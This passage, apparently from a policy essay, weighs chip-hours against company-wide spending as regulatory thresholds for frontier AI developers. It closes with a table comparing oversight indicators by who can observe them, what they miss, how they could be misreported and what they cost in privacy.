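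The choice of unit affects how much inference counts. A company that runs 10,000 H100s all year uses 87.6 million chip-hours, but it performs eight times as many operations if it trains models at 40% of the chips' peak speed as it does in decode at 5%. Counting chip-hours therefore treats an hour of decode the same as an hour of training, but the regulator must then decide how many hours on an H100 equal one on a TPU 8i or an LPU. Measuring spending avoids most of that problem, because buyers pay for memory and bandwidth as well as arithmetic.

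However, Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost $100 million to $200 million in a year and $10 million to $40 million in two. A fixed limit would still catch the biggest spenders, who would probably still have the most capable models, but it would miss companies that reached today's level later and more cheaply. backslashN has a similar worry about agreements that rely on verifying compute, because frontier models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP suggest that small, unmonitored clusters could soon be dangerous.

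Financial records are easier to check than a developer's account of its research. Auditors and tax authorities already examine them, and listed companies must publish some of them. Tech Trenches notes that, before its shares were listed, Anthropic disclosed a delay to its next pre-training run in a filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Still, nobody outside the company could check the dates. Unlisted companies publish much less, and a state laboratory may publish nothing.

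A company could stay below a spending limit by moving costs to a subsidiary or partner, or by receiving computing power as part of an investment. Regulators could add together the spending of related companies, as the November export rule does with linked data centres. They would also need to define AI spending narrowly enough to leave out companies that only run recommender systems or buy AI services for their staff. Spending totals include no user data, and a company could report them to a regulator without publishing them.

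A total also doesn't show what a company's models can do or what its agents are working on. A regulator could still use it to choose which companies to visit, and evaluators could then examine those companies' compute records and test their strongest internal models.

| Indicator | Who can observe it | What it misses | How someone could misreport it | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute allocation and research automation | Developers and evaluators with inside access | Whether the research leads to progress | Relabelling internal work | Low for users, high for trade secrets |
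| Customer checks and usage records | Cloud and API providers | Downloaded models and developers' own chips | False identities, divided accounts or altered records | High if records include content |
| Capability tests at stated budgets | Evaluators with access to the model | Number of copies and untested models | Testing a weaker version or using a small budget | Low for users, high for trade secrets |
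| Company-wide spending or compute | Auditors, tax authorities and financial regulators | Small companies with capable models | Moving costs to affiliates or partners | Low |
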